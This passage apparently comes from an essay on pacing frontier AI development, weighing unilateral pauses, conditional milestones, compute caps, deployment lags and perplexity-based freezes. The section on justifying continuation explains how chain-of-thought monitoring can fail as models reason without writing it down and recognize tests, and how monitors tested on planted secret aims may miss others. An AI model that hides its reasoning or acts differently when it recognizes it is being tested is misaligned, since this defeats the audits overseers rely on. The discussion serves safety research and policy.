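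In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, published on 3 November, Irving (2026) defends a less absolute pause than opponents assume. One company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its example did not persuade others. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. The plan to resume addresses part of Amodei's concern about authoritarian states, because the company would not keep waiting while everyone else went ahead. However, it would still lose some of its lead during the pause.

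Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would also pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

### What would justify going on?

Any limit that depends on a condition needs evidence that the condition has been met. Pachocki gives the example of a milestone that requires a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, because he expects "further degradation" in the main methods people use today to audit a model's alignment. An auditor typically puts a model in a test situation and reads its written reasoning for signs of bad goals. Better base models weaken this method because they do more reasoning without writing it down and more often recognize that they are being tested. As models improve, an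 audit that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

It is unclear how anyone would show that a successor works. Researchers could train a model to have a secret aim and test whether the new monitor finds it. A monitor that fails is clearly not ready, but one that succeeds can detect aims like the planted one and might still miss an aim that arose by accident in ordinary training and looks quite different inside the network.

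If Stein-Perlman is right that no known method gives strong evidence of safety, the limit would hold back both safe and dangerous models, because nobody could tell them apart. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let the companies continue. The companies would then go on as before, he writes, "but now with a stamp of approval".

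Pachocki could reply that his milestone is more modest than proof of safety, and that laboratories could check whether a new monitor detects things that today's monitors miss. But a better monitor may still not be good enough for a model at 0.68. Milestones that are easier to verify show less about whether continuing is safe. Neither he nor his critics have suggested one that is achievable within a few years and would settle that question.

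Compute caps and deployment lags avoid this problem at first. In Lifland's terms, a fixed cap is unconditional, so it can slow research without anyone judging a model's safety. That is a considerable advantage while the science is so weak. But someone will eventually have to decide whether to raise the cap, and will need much the same evidence about safety. A lag needs no such decision because it expires on its own.

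### Combining the proposals

Perplexity could still be useful if laboratories chose another kind of limit. Ajeya Cotra implied this by supporting the measure for many possible pacing schemes. For example, it could show whether a compute cap was working. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling by 0.156 a year after the company cut its research computing power, the cap would not be slowing pretraining.

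A freeze could use the measure more directly if OpenAI agreed not to use any model for AI research whose base model scored below 0.76. OpenAI could still train such models and sell them to customers. The rule wouldn't limit gains from post-training, so the laboratories would also need a capability test. But it would restrict the use of AI to build its successors, which Stein-Perlman considers crucial, and OpenAI would know whether the rule covered a new model as soon as pretraining ended.
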